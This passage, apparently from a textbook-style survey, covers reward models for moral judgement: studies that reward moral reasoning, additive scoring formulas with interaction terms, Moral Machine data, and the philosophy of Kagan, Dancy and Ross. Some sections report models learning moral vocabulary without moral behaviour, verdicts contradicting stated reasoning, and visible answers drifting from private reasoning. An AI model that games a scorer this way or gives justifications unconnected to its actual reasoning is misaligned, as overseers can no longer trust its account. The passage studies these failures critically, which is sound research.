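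Three studies rewarded a model for how it reasoned about moral questions. In each, whatever scored the reasoning took the place of a reward model.

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained a small model to decide dilemmas as a utilitarian would, or as someone who believes in duties or virtues would. They took dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which action each theory favours. The model earned 3 points for choosing that action, lost 1 for choosing the other and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word from a list of the theory's keywords that appeared in its reasoning, up to a maximum of 2.

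The keyword score, which An and Du present as a reward for reasoning, measures vocabulary. Once a model chooses the right action, using seven keywords raises its reward from 3 to 5, whether or not they form an argument. But a model gains nothing by choosing the wrong action and filling its reasoning with keywords, since that would earn at most 1 point and the right action alone earns 3.

They trained on 119 dilemmas and tested on 50 others. Alignment with utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964 on their scale, and alignment with duty-based ethics from 0.207 to 0.657. The model trained on virtue ethics did not improve. The scores come from a formula that exaggerates differences between the theories, so they can't be read as shares of decisions. They also come from the point in training when each model did best on the test dilemmas. The models did learn to choose differently in dilemmas they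 hadn't seen, but without a comparison that leaves out the keywords, the reward for actions could explain the whole change.

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) had language models play a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The models earned points from the game, plus a grade from 0 to 4 for their moral reasoning from an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Singh then tested them on other moral scenarios under adversarial instructions to take on a role that disregards morality. Each action had a score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as harm and deception, and lower scores were more ethical.

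Under these attacks, the score of the untrained model with 27 billion parameters rose by an average of 0.175. After training on the judge's grades, with some attacks included in the training, it rose by only 0.030. After training on a reward for cooperative actions instead of reasoning, it rose by 0.045. Singh also trained a model on random rewards with the same exposure to attacks, and its score rose by 0.168. Something in the judge's grades therefore made the model more resistant than exposure to attacks alone did. It may not have been their moral content, since Singh didn't test a judge that graded something other than morality. Attacks that used fictional characters still had a large effect.

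The training also lowered accuracy on 200 ETHICS questions from 78% to about 67%. Singh found that this model's answers had really changed, so the fall wasn't due to garbled output. The commonsense part of ETHICS contains mostly clear cases, so the loss is hard to attribute to reasonable disagreement. Singh did not validate the judge against human moral judgements, and one research group supplied the ethical scores for the actions, so both the training and the main test depend on standards that few people have checked.

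In an earlier version of the experiment, which used a model with only 2 billion parameters, the judge gave nearly the same grade every time. Singh concludes that this model learned to produce moral language without behaving more morally. The gap between language and behaviour seemed to narrow in larger models, but Singh warns that they could still learn to use phrases the judge grades highly or to reproduce its opinions.

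In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind had a model judge its own arguments. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the point of view of one ethical theory. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments twice, reversing the order the second time. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons earned higher rewards.

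They checked this judge against 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. When the judge gave the same answer whichever argument came first, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 93.3% where people strongly preferred one argument and was close to chance where they only slightly preferred one. But nobody compared the judge's preferences with human ratings of the arguments it later rewarded. People can also agree on which argument is better made while disagreeing about which conclusion is right.

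Training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often, so its answers read more like rulings. When it gave advice on everyday conflicts, it hedged in 6.2% of replies, down from 25.5%.

Its judgement didn't improve. In conflicts between two people, it sided with the person telling the story in about 44% of cases, compared with 45% before. It accepted a questionable premise from the user slightly more often (7.5% compared with 5.2%) and identified the moral of a fable slightly less often (53.4% compared with 56.5%). De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict does so in the easiest way, by starting from whatever the user has said. A nurse who writes that she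 gave a dying man some peace might then get a firm verdict that never questions whether she did.

| Study | How it scored reasoning | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and Du | Keywords, with a separate reward for the action | Choices in new dilemmas matched two of three theories better | Alignment with virtue ethics |
| Singh | Grades from an AI judge | Resistance to harmful role instructions | Accuracy on ETHICS, which fell |
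| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | The model's comparisons of its own arguments | Stable verdicts when options changed places | Siding with the narrator, accepting premises, understanding fables |

The studies used different models and tests, so the table can't rank their methods. Each method changed behaviour outside its training cases. But people didn't rate the trained models' moral reasoning in any of the three studies, so it is uncertain whether the reasoning improved or only came to resemble what the scorer rewards. The tournament is the clearest warning, because its judge had passed a reasonable test against human ratings. Simpler methods can also produce stable verdicts. With just four suitable examples in its prompt, an untrained model changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time when the options were reversed, and it accepted the user's framing in 29% of replies.

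### When a better explanation contains offensive material

A good moral explanation sometimes has to mention ugly things. If a user asks why a joke is racist, a useful answer names the group and the stereotype that the joke relies on. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models allow for this. The study had language models explain about 31,000 social media posts using three amounts of information: the post alone, the post with a human label for how offensive it was, and the post with both that label and human notes on the target and the stereotype.

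Two existing reward models scored the richest explanation above the one with only the label in just 28% and 23% of cases. Language models acting as judges did so even less often. They also tended to give lower scores to text that an automatic detector rated as more offensive or negative. This fits the earlier finding that many reward models give low scores to the names of minority groups, whatever the context.

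However, people only modestly prefer the richer explanations. On offensive posts, they preferred the richest explanation to the label-based one 59% of the time, and to the one based only on the post 60% of the time. They put all three in the expected order for only 21% of offensive posts, compared with 17% for random ranking. The existing reward models still favor rich explanations much less than people do. But the researchers' own reward model, which they trained to prefer more information, chose the richest explanation over the label-based one 79% of the time, so it may have overcorrected.

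A developer who uses an ordinary reward model to grade reasons could therefore teach an assistant to be vague. The model might score "This post is disrespectful" above a sentence that explains what the post implies and about whom, even though only the second sentence gives readers something to check.

### Principles that come with an explanation

Developers can also supply the reasons themselves. For example, they can train a model on the principle that it shouldn't deceive people, along with the reason that people need true information to make their own decisions. The reason may help the model with cases the principle doesn't settle, such as whether planning a surprise party counts as deception.

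Some evidence suggests that training on principles works. According to De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, safety improved with deliberative alignment, a 2024 method that trains models to reason about written safety rules before answering. In the Alibaba study, Wang and colleagues compared reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. One that first identifies which principles apply averaged 83.8% across the two, and their own best model, trained on human reasons, averaged 84.6%. Giving a model a rule only at the time of use seems less reliable. When Singh put a safety instruction before the attacks, it reduced the effect of the fictional characters by 1% to 14% in the largest model but mostly made things worse in the smaller models.

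None of these comparisons separates the effect of a principle from the effect of its explanation. To do that, a developer would have to train two models on the same principles, one with the explanations and one without, and test them on cases where a principle's wording and its purpose lead to different judgments. If both models treat the surprise party as a serious deception, the explanations haven't added much.

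### Whether the reason drives the score

A generative reward model writes its reasons before its verdict, so they can affect the verdict, unlike an explanation added afterwards. But the model still has access to both replies when it produces the verdict, and it may rely on something its reasons omit. Machidon and colleagues therefore treat the reasons in their data only as what a model expresses, not as evidence of what caused its answer.

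The link between a model's stated reasoning and its verdict can be very loose. In one run, Wang and colleagues rewarded their model only for matching human reasons and not for its verdict. The model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, so they multiplied the reward for reasons by the reward for verdicts. The combined reward gives the model a strong incentive to get both right, but it doesn't ensure that the reasoning produces the verdict. People also rationalise, so even a perfect match with human reasons would show only that the person and the model give the same account of their verdicts.

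In the tournament study, the model reasoned privately before writing a visible answer. The researchers applied the training signal only to the answer, hoping to leave the private reasoning undisturbed. After training, the reasoning and the answer shared 35% less vocabulary. When the researchers applied the signal to both, the overlap hardly changed. Shared vocabulary is a crude measure, but the result suggests that training can make a model's visible justification diverge from the reasoning that came before it.

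A developer can test a reward model's stated reason, as she would an annotator's, by changing what it refers to. If the model writes that reply B ignores the second call, she can add a sentence about the call to B and see whether B's score rises. She should also try an irrelevant sentence of the same length, in case the model favors longer replies. Or she can edit the written reason to say that B deals with the call well, then let the model finish and see whether its verdict changes. If it does, the reason probably has some influence on the verdict. If it doesn't, the model may have had another sufficient reason, as people often do, or what it wrote about the second call may have had no effect on the score.

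## Breaking moral judgement into components

An annotator who thinks that honesty and comfort both matter in the nurse case has to weigh one against the other before she can choose a reply. A developer can do the weighing herself, by collecting a separate score for each and combining the scores with a formula. The simplest formula is the additive model,

r(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + ... + wₖsₖ(x).

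Here x is the reply or act being evaluated. Each component score s measures one aspect of x, such as honesty or harm, and each weight w is a fixed number that sets how much that aspect counts.

Developers use versions of this formula under several names. A multi-objective reward uses a separate scorer for each quality, as Meta's researchers did in 2025 when they combined helpfulness, safety and Love scores. A rule check gives points if the output meets a condition, such as containing one of An and Du's keywords. A rubric is a longer list of conditions, often written for one question. For the nurse case, a rubric might give 3 points for saying that the patient was deceived and 2 for mentioning his comfort, and deduct 4 for inventing facts about the family. An AI grader marks each condition as met or not, so each s is 1 or 0 and the points are the weights.

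Splitting the judgement makes the questions clearer. "Does this reply mislead anyone?" is easier to answer than "Which reply is better?", and the crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF study agreed more often when they labelled helpfulness and safety separately. Splitting also makes the trade-off between components explicit. Suppose reply A scores 4 for honesty and 1 for compassion, and reply B scores 2 and 4. If honesty has weight w and compassion has 1 − w, A receives 1 + 3w and B receives 4 − 2w, so A wins whenever w is above 0.6. The company can publish that weight, defend it, and change it later without collecting new annotations.

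However, the formula rests on the moral assumption that a point of compassion is worth the same in every reply, so enough compassion can make up for any amount of dishonesty. Developers can avoid this by multiplying some scores instead of adding them, as the Alibaba researchers did with reasons and verdicts.

### Harm, intent and both

A woman sweetening a visitor's coffee from a jar that may hold poison is a convenient test case, because harm and intent can each occur without the other. The table gives invented ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much blame she deserves.

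| | Visitor unharmed | Visitor dies |
|---|---|---|
| She means no harm | 0 | 2 |
| She means to poison him | 5 | 9 |

Harm alone adds 2 and intent alone adds 5, so the additive model predicts 7 for the successful poisoning. The rating is 9. To reach it, the developer needs an interaction term, a further amount that applies only when both components are present:

blame = 2h + 5i + 2hi,

where h is 1 if the visitor dies, i is 1 if she meant to kill him, and each is 0 otherwise. The same formula can be written as (2 + 2i)h + 5i, in which harm has a weight of 2 in an accident and 4 in a murder. Letting weights depend on the situation is therefore the same thing as adding interactions. Developers who have a small network choose the weights for each prompt are adding interactions without listing them.

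If the developer fitted a purely additive model to all four ratings by least squares, it would predict −0.5, 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5. Each prediction is off by only half a point, which she might attribute to noise. But the −0.5 would assign negative blame to a woman who serves a harmless cup of coffee.

Part of an interaction like this may come from the rating scale. Raising each rating to the power 0.71 turns 0, 2, 5 and 9 into about 0, 1.64, 3.14 and 4.76, and the two middle values then add up almost exactly to the last. If annotators use the top of the scale more freely than the bottom, the extra 2 points could reflect that habit rather than blame. But if harm raised the blame in one case and lowered it in another, rescaling could not remove the interaction without changing the order of the ratings.

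With k components there are k(k − 1)/2 possible interactions between pairs and 2ᵏ − k − 1 interactions of all sizes.

| Components | Pairs | Triples | Interactions of all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |

Most of these are probably too small to matter, but the developer doesn't know in advance which ones to keep.

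### What simple models miss in the Moral Machine data

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for the interactions that matter in one very large set of moral choices. They used about 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine website, in which an empty driverless car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their additive model gave a weight to each of twenty kinds of character, such as a man, a girl or a dog. It also had a penalty for a group that the car could spare only by swerving, and one for a group crossing illegally. The difference between the two groups' totals gave the probability of saving one of them, by the same formula as in a Bradley-Terry model. (The kidney studies inferred people's weights from their choices in a similar way.)

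With these 22 numbers, the additive model correctly predicted 75.6% of decisions it hadn't seen. A neural network with more than 3,000 parameters was only slightly more accurate on average, at 76.8%. Even predicting the majority choice in every dilemma would be right only 80.4% of the time, because people disagree.

The average concealed large errors on particular kinds of dilemma. The usual way to find such errors is to look at where a model differs most from the data, but the expected squared difference is the model's true squared error plus the variance of the noise. Among millions of dilemmas, the largest differences are mostly due to noise. In one dilemma, for example, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to spare a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% did. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the additive model with the neural network,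 which smooths out noise, instead of with the raw data. This works only if the network's errors are smaller than the noise, and on small samples the network did worse than the additive model.

The two models' predictions differed most when a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The additive model had learned penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. Each was reasonable, but together they outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. In the five worst cases, the model predicted that 64% to 75% of people would let the car kill the human, but only 20% to 37% did.

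The researchers fixed this by adding a feature for choices between humans and animals. They then added others, such as one for choices between young and old people, followed by combinations of two or three features. After four rounds, the model matched the network's 76.8% and a person could still read every weight. Trying every combination of the network's 42 inputs would have been much less practical, because there are over 11,000 combinations of three inputs alone. It might not have worked either, because the researchers estimate that features like "humans against animals" are at least as complex as twenty-way interactions between the inputs. Improving an additive model therefore sometimes requires a person to think of a better component.

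Three preregistered experiments confirmed interactions that the search had suggested. In the first, people choosing between a human and a dog saved the human 11% to 28% less often when the human was a criminal.

The second experiment tested additivity directly. People chose between a child and an old person, and then between the same two with another adult added to each side. In an additive model, the two extra adults cancel out. They roughly canceled when the child's side was crossing legally, but when it was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save the child once the adults were added. Three of the four differences the researchers predicted were statistically significant. This may be because people excuse a child for not knowing the rules but expect an adult to know them.

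The third experiment used crossings without a signal, where nobody can tell who is in the wrong. People treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian, but treated a man or a fat person in its path almost as if they had broken the law.

A developer would probably want a reward model to excuse the child, but not to presume that fat people are guilty. Both patterns improve predictions of what people choose, so she can't use predictive accuracy to decide which to keep. Because the interactions are named, she can delete one, whereas the neural network predicts just as well but doesn't list its interactions.

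### When people allow exceptions to a rule

A rule check subtracts the same amount whenever a case contains a given feature, such as pushing into a queue. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected 148 short cases about breaking one of three rules, which forbid jumping a queue, interfering with other people's property, and "cannonballing" into the pool at an imaginary summer camp. Only 5% of people would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours go to the front of the queue, but 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting.

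The additive model can account for the queue cases, because a large enough benefit outweighs a fixed penalty. The pool cases are harder because how much a splash counts depends on why the rule exists, which is an interaction. In some cases the camp has banned cannonballing because the splashes ruin children's paintings, and in others because the noise distracts the children. A child who jumps in quietly but makes a big splash defeats the purpose of the first ban, and only 32% of people would allow it. Under the second ban, the same splash does no damage.

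The researchers also tried to get a language model to make exceptions as people do. They asked InstructGPT about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before asking for a verdict. These questions raised its F1 score, a measure that penalises giving the same answer every time, from 53.9 to 64.5. Accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%, and always answering "no" would have scored 60.8%. Without the extra questions, nearly all of the model's errors were cases where it rejected exceptions that people accepted. Its explanations usually quoted the rule and ignored the new circumstances.

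InstructGPT is long obsolete, so these figures are out of date, but they illustrate why splitting a judgement into parts helps only if the scorer can judge those parts. The whole method relied on identifying whether an act violated the rule's purpose, and the model was worst at this, scoring below random guessing.

### Does purity deserve its own score?

A developer needs a list of components before she can set any weights. One well-known list comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that people have five innate moral mechanisms, concerned with harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity is the most disputed. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research and finds about nine different understandings of the term, from respecting God to not eating disgusting things. Psychologists have applied it to selling one's soul,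 keeping an untidy room and wearing clothes that don't match. Gray and colleagues argue that these acts have little in common except that they do no obvious harm to another person.

The reviewers found strong evidence that purity is important in moral rhetoric, and ambiguous evidence that concern for it varies between cultures. They found relatively little evidence that purity is one coherent thing, and no good evidence that it has its own psychological mechanism. They propose that people condemn "impure" acts because they perceive harm in them. Gray and another reviewer, Chelsea Schein, developed this rival theory, so they are not neutral judges. But the interviews about Julie and Mark, the standard example of a harmless impurity, also support it, since most of the students who condemned the siblings believed that harm would follow.

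If the reviewers are right, a purity score would partly count harm a second time. Suppose the developer gives harm a weight of 0.5 and purity a weight of 0.2. If annotators' purity ratings mostly rise and fall with the harm they perceive, harm's effective weight is closer to 0.7. The same problem affects any list of components that overlap, such as harm and disrespect.

A separate purity score still has some value. In interviews in India, Brahmins condemned a son who ate chicken soon after his father's death, partly because they believed it would stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. An annotator who doesn't share that belief would give the meal a harm score of zero. A purity question might capture the objection, but asking people from that community who they think gets hurt would be more accurate.

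### Moral and other judgements in 14 language models

If a language model supplies the scores, it also matters whether it can judge morality separately from manners or good sense. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) investigated this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* by examining the internals of 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, and five people checked what kind of difference each pair contained. "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking" the child differ morally, while greeting and avoiding the host of a party differ in etiquette. Other pairs differ in prudence, taste or the quality of evidence.

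Each model completed the phrases with words such as "good" or "wrong". The researchers then copied the output of one attention head (a part of the model that carries information between words) from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse one. They measured the head's contribution by how far the answer moved. They had already picked out ten heads in each model that seemed to be moral, because these heads affected moral phrases much more than neutral ones.

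The ten heads were just as important for the other standards as for morality. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on etiquette, prudence and the rest, was 1.00 when the phrase ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". Disabling them removed about a fifth to a quarter of a model's preference for the better phrase, whichever standard applied. Earlier comparisons could easily have missed this, because a head that responds to any judgement of good and bad seems specific to morality when moral sentences are compared only with neutral ones.

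The models did represent which standard was involved. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", their answers matched the human annotators' 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight smallest models, tampering with this information weakened moral judgements by 2% to 11%, and weakened other judgements less or not at all. So these models seem to have a shared mechanism for judging things good or bad, with a small contribution that is specific to morality. Liga and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether human minds work the same way.

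A model's scores for "harmful" and "rude" may both come largely from a single signal that the reply is bad, in which case a blunt but harmless reply would lose points twice. The study didn't test this, and its models completed short phrases instead of scoring replies. When the task was choosing between two labelled options, which is closer to what a reward model does, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half the models. A developer can check her own scorer by making a reply ruder without changing its advice. If the harm score rises, the scorer isn't measuring harm and rudeness separately.

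### Kagan's additive fallacy

Everything so far concerns how people and models judge. A philosophical objection to additivity concerns which acts are right, so it would stand even if the additive model predicted everybody's verdicts perfectly. It comes from Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, and its target is a kind of argument that James Rachels made famous. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels's argument runs as follows:

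1. The two cases are alike, except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If a factor matters morally, then changing it and nothing else makes a moral difference in every pair of cases.
4. So the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself.

Kagan rejects the third premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argues that the premise relies on the hidden assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. If that were true, each factor would add the same amount everywhere, so a factor that added nothing for Smith and Jones would add nothing anywhere.

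Kagan raises two objections to the assumption. First, someone could describe another pair of equally well-matched cases in which killing seems far worse than letting die. The same reasoning would prove that the difference does matter in itself, contradicting Rachels. Second, he asks why the factors should be added rather than, say, multiplied. A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut, but if the patient's consent multiplies the wrongness of the injury by zero, the injury counts heavily against the attacker and not at all against the surgeon.

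A defender of Rachels could reply that one of the two pairs must be badly matched, and that some other difference between its cases produces the intuition. That is possible, but the defender would have to identify the difference. Otherwise, there is no reason to trust the Smith and Jones pair over the other one.

Kagan's objection also limits what a developer can learn by changing one fact in a case, the method suggested earlier for emotions and stated reasons. A fact that makes no difference in one case may matter in others, so she should vary it in several cases before dropping it from her list.

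Brown (2020) replies in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that additivity rules out much less than philosophers have supposed. His main example is Kant's view that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, which no single value for happiness can fit. But Brown points out that "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap, since each implies that she is virtuous or happy, and adding their values counts the overlap twice. Removing the overlap from "she is happy" leaves "if she is virtuous, she is happy". This can have a different value from "if she is vicious, she is happy", so Kant's view is compatible with adding values. Brown shows that almost any evaluation of whole cases can be rewritten as a sum in this way.

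In the poisoning example, this means treating "she caused the death she intended" as a third component worth 2 points, which makes the total of 9 a plain sum. This is a fair answer to the objection that additivity is absurd in principle. It helps less when a developer has already chosen the components, because she still has to check against her data whether those particular scores add up.

### Dancy's holism and Ross's duties

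For Kagan's purposes, it is enough that a factor matters more in some cases than in others. Jonathan Dancy argues that it can change sides. In a passage quoted in PhilPapers' *moral particularism*, he writes that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, "or even a reason on the other side". This view is called holism about reasons, and it supports his particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. The argument can be set out like this:

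1. That an act gives somebody pleasure usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure in his work counts against it.
2. Reasons in general behave like this, so what a feature contributes depends on the other features of the case.
3. So no principle that gives a feature a fixed contribution is reliable.
4. No finite list of exceptions would repair such principles.
5. So good moral judgement can't depend on having them.

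The first premise is widely accepted, but it is only one example, and the second premise needs it to be typical. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, separates a weak holism, which allows for some reasons that never vary, from Dancy's strong version, which doesn't. He objects that Dancy's examples concern reasons that are not ultimate. Mentioning the second call counts in favour of reply A, for instance, but only because the call bears on what the patient would suffer, so it isn't surprising that the importance of mentioning it varies. Crisp's own candidate for an invariant reason is that an act causes suffering to a creature that can't reason, which he finds hard to see as anything but a point against the act. Schwarz's defence of adding up values, in *Is value additive?*, similarly starts from things that people want for their own sake, such as being free from pain.

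The fourth premise matters most for reward models, because a formula can handle a change of sign. A developer could give pleasure a weight of +2 and add an interaction of −5 for pleasure in somebody's suffering, so that the torturer's enjoyment counts for −3. Dancy's conclusion follows only if she would have to keep adding such terms forever. Even then, the conclusion might matter less to her than to a moral philosopher, because a reward model may well need the help of moral principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of the view allows that some moral principles may exist but treats them as crutches, which a morally sensitive person wouldn't need.

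W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, took a position between the additive model and Dancy's. He listed several "prima facie" duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping others and not harming them. Each always counts in the same direction, but another duty can outweigh it. On this view, the nurse's lie counts against what she did even if comforting the patient was right overall, which would explain why she might still owe his family an apology. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty outweighs the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes him as accepting principles about prima facie duties but being a particularist about what to do overall.

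| | Fixed weights | Adding up the components | Using components at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan | Rejects them, because a factor's effect can vary | Rejects it as a general assumption | Has no objection |
| Dancy | Rejects them, along with fixed signs | Rejects it | Accepts that features count for or against an act in a particular case, but not that a finite list covers all cases |
| Ross | Keeps fixed signs but gives no weights | Offers no formula for the overall verdict | Accepts a short list |

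None of the three denies that honesty and harm are sensible things to ask about. To show that a set of components is inadequate, a critic needs two cases with identical component scores that people still judge differently after reflection. The developer must then add whatever distinguishes the two cases. If another such pair always turns up, Dancy is right for practical purposes. The Moral Machine model caught up with the neural network after four rounds, which is some evidence against him, but 42 numbers described everything in those dilemmas, while a user's account of a family quarrel can include details outside any fixed list.

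### What interaction terms cost

A formula that includes yes-or-no components and every possible interaction between them can reproduce any pattern of verdicts based on those components. This fully answers Kagan's objection, but it answers Dancy's only for the listed components. The formula's terms are also difficult to estimate.

Suppose that 25 people rate each of the four coffee cases, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5. Each average then has a standard error of 0.5. The interaction is 9 − 5 − 2 + 0, which combines four averages, so its standard error is √4 × 0.5 = 1. The estimate is 2, with a margin of error of about 2, so the developer can barely distinguish it from zero. The average effect of harm across the same cases has a standard error of only 0.5, so she would need four times as many ratings to estimate the interaction as precisely. An interaction between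 three components combines eight averages, so its estimate is even less certain. She also needs examples of every combination, and some, such as a failed poisoning, are rare in ordinary conversations.

Adding weights for pairs of components also makes the system harder to understand. Ten weights fit on a page, and a member of the public can argue with them. Adding a weight for every pair brings the total to 55. If the weight on harm depends on intent, consent and the victim's age, the company can no longer say simply how much harm counts.

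It therefore makes sense to add a few interactions and test each one on new data, as Agrawal and colleagues did. A developer who plans to optimise against the score has a further reason to choose carefully, because the trained assistant will look for combinations that the formula overrates. Say that honesty h and compassion c each run from 0 to 5 and have a weight of 0.5. A frank but cool reply to the nurse, with h = 4 and c = 1, scores 2.5. So does a reply with h = 0 and c = 5, which warmly assures her that nobody was deceived. An assistant can produce warm falsehoods in any quantity, so this is an interaction worth paying for. If compassion counts only in proportion to honesty, as in

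r = 0.5h + 0.1hc,

the best possible reply still scores 5, the frank one scores 2.4, and the warm falsehood scores nothing.

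## What to learn when verdicts, emotions and reasons disagree

Suppose an annotator judges that the nurse's lie was wrong, but smiles as she reads about it and says afterwards that she felt warmth towards the nurse. In her written reasons, she says that the patient was owed the truth and that the lie gave him a peaceful evening. Her verdict supports reply A, which condemns the lie, but her warmth supports reply B, which excuses it. Her written reasons include one for each reply.

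An emotion and a verdict may only seem to conflict. A person may feel warmly towards a nurse who lied, because the nurse meant well, and still judge the lie wrong because it deceived someone. These signals are consistent because the warmth is towards the nurse and the verdict is about the lie, so the best reply might say that the nurse was kind and the lie was wrong. The signals conflict only if both are about the same thing, for instance if the warmth is approval of the lie itself.

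When verdicts, emotions and reasons disagree, the developer needs a policy for what the reward model should learn. Suppose she converts each signal to a scale from −10 (very wrong) to 10 (very good), and the verdict gets −3, the warmth gets 5, and the reasons get 0 because they cancel each other out.

| Policy | Score for the lie | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust one signal | −3, if she trusts the verdict | One signal is clearly closest to the target | All of that signal's errors enter the score |
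| Average the signals | Between −3 and 5, depending on the weights | All the signals measure the same target and mostly err separately | A poor signal can spoil a good one |
| Use one signal to check another | −3, marked for review | The second signal can expose mistakes in the first | Mistakes that affect both go unnoticed |
| Ask again after reflection | Whatever the annotator then concludes | The target is her considered view | It is slow, and reflection can add errors |

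Most developers trust the verdict, often without considering an alternative.

### The measurement model behind averaging

Averaging makes sense if every signal is a noisy measurement of one quantity, as several thermometers measure one temperature. Write t for the target and

xᵢ = t + eᵢ

for signal i, where the error eᵢ averages zero and has variance vᵢ. The developer takes a weighted average of the signals, with weights that add up to 1. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is the sum of wᵢ²vᵢ. It is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/vᵢ, and it then equals 1 divided by the sum of all the 1/vᵢ.

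If we use only the verdict and the emotion, and their error variances are 1 and 4, the inverse variances are 1 and 0.25. Dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, slightly lower than the verdict's variance of 1. The lie scores 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 5 = −1.4.

Equal weights would give a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the verdict alone. They would also give a score of +1, which reverses the verdict. Adding a second signal with equal weight helps only if its error variance is less than three times that of the first.

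The model also predicts how often signals should conflict. It gives the difference between the annotator's verdict and warmth a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2. The two are actually 8 points apart, and normally distributed errors would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 cases. A developer who sees many such gaps should doubt that both signals measure the same thing. Averaging is therefore easiest to justify when the signals nearly agree, but it also changes the result least in those cases.

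Errors can also be shared. Suppose the annotator knows the story only from the nurse, who left out that the patient had asked never to be lied to. Her verdict, warmth and reasons will then all be too lenient. If a shared error c has variance 0.5, each signal becomes

xᵢ = t + c + eᵢ.

Because the weights add up to 1, the average contains all of c, and its variance is 0.5 plus the variance left from the independent errors. For the verdict and the emotion, the total is 1.3 instead of 0.8. With ten signals that each have an independent error variance of 1, the total would be 0.6, and with a hundred it would be 0.51, but adding more signals can't bring it below 0.5.

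Signals that all come from one person are likely to share errors. A prejudice against the nurse could affect the annotator's facial expression, her verdict and the reasons she looks for. If she worked out her reasons only after reaching her verdict, they may repeat the same error while appearing to confirm the verdict.

Shared errors are also hard to detect. If the errors were independent, the covariance of two signals across many cases would equal the variance of the target, and the developer could subtract it from each signal's variance to find how much of that variance was error. But a shared error that varies from case to case raises the covariance just as real moral differences between the cases do. Asking the same people again measures only how much their answers fluctuate, so it would miss a stable prejudice.

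The model assumes that annotators are giving evidence about t. If they instead have the authority to decide how an assistant treats kind lies, their verdicts are votes rather than measurements, and averaging in a smile would change a vote someone cast deliberately. If the annotators are extending the designers' judgement to more cases, the model works fairly well, because the designers can answer a sample of cases themselves and measure how far each signal is from their own answers.

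### Combining six kinds of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this formula. Their tasks involved simulated walking robots, a robot arm and cars on a road. They generated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations of good behaviour and corrections of poor behaviour. They also generated "descriptions", which rate a type of situation and action instead of a particular attempt, and comparisons between descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each type of feedback, usually with 10,000 examples, and then used each model to train new agents.

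The two types of feedback based on descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations did better for a swimming robot. Other types often matched or beat ordinary comparisons, the type developers use most.

The researchers then combined all six reward models, once with a plain average and once with more weight on the less uncertain models. For one running robot, the combination matched the best single feedback type. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse. In a preliminary experiment with the running robot, every pair of feedback types that left out corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type in that experiment, and combinations that included them did worse. This fits the calculation above, in which giving a poor signal too much weight makes the average worse than a good signal alone.

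The uncertainty weights depended on how much the parts of a reward model disagreed with one another, not on how far the feedback was from the true reward. This weakness would matter more in moral tasks. If annotators were consistently biased, a reward model could learn the bias, make confident predictions and receive a large weight. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates may be poorly calibrated.

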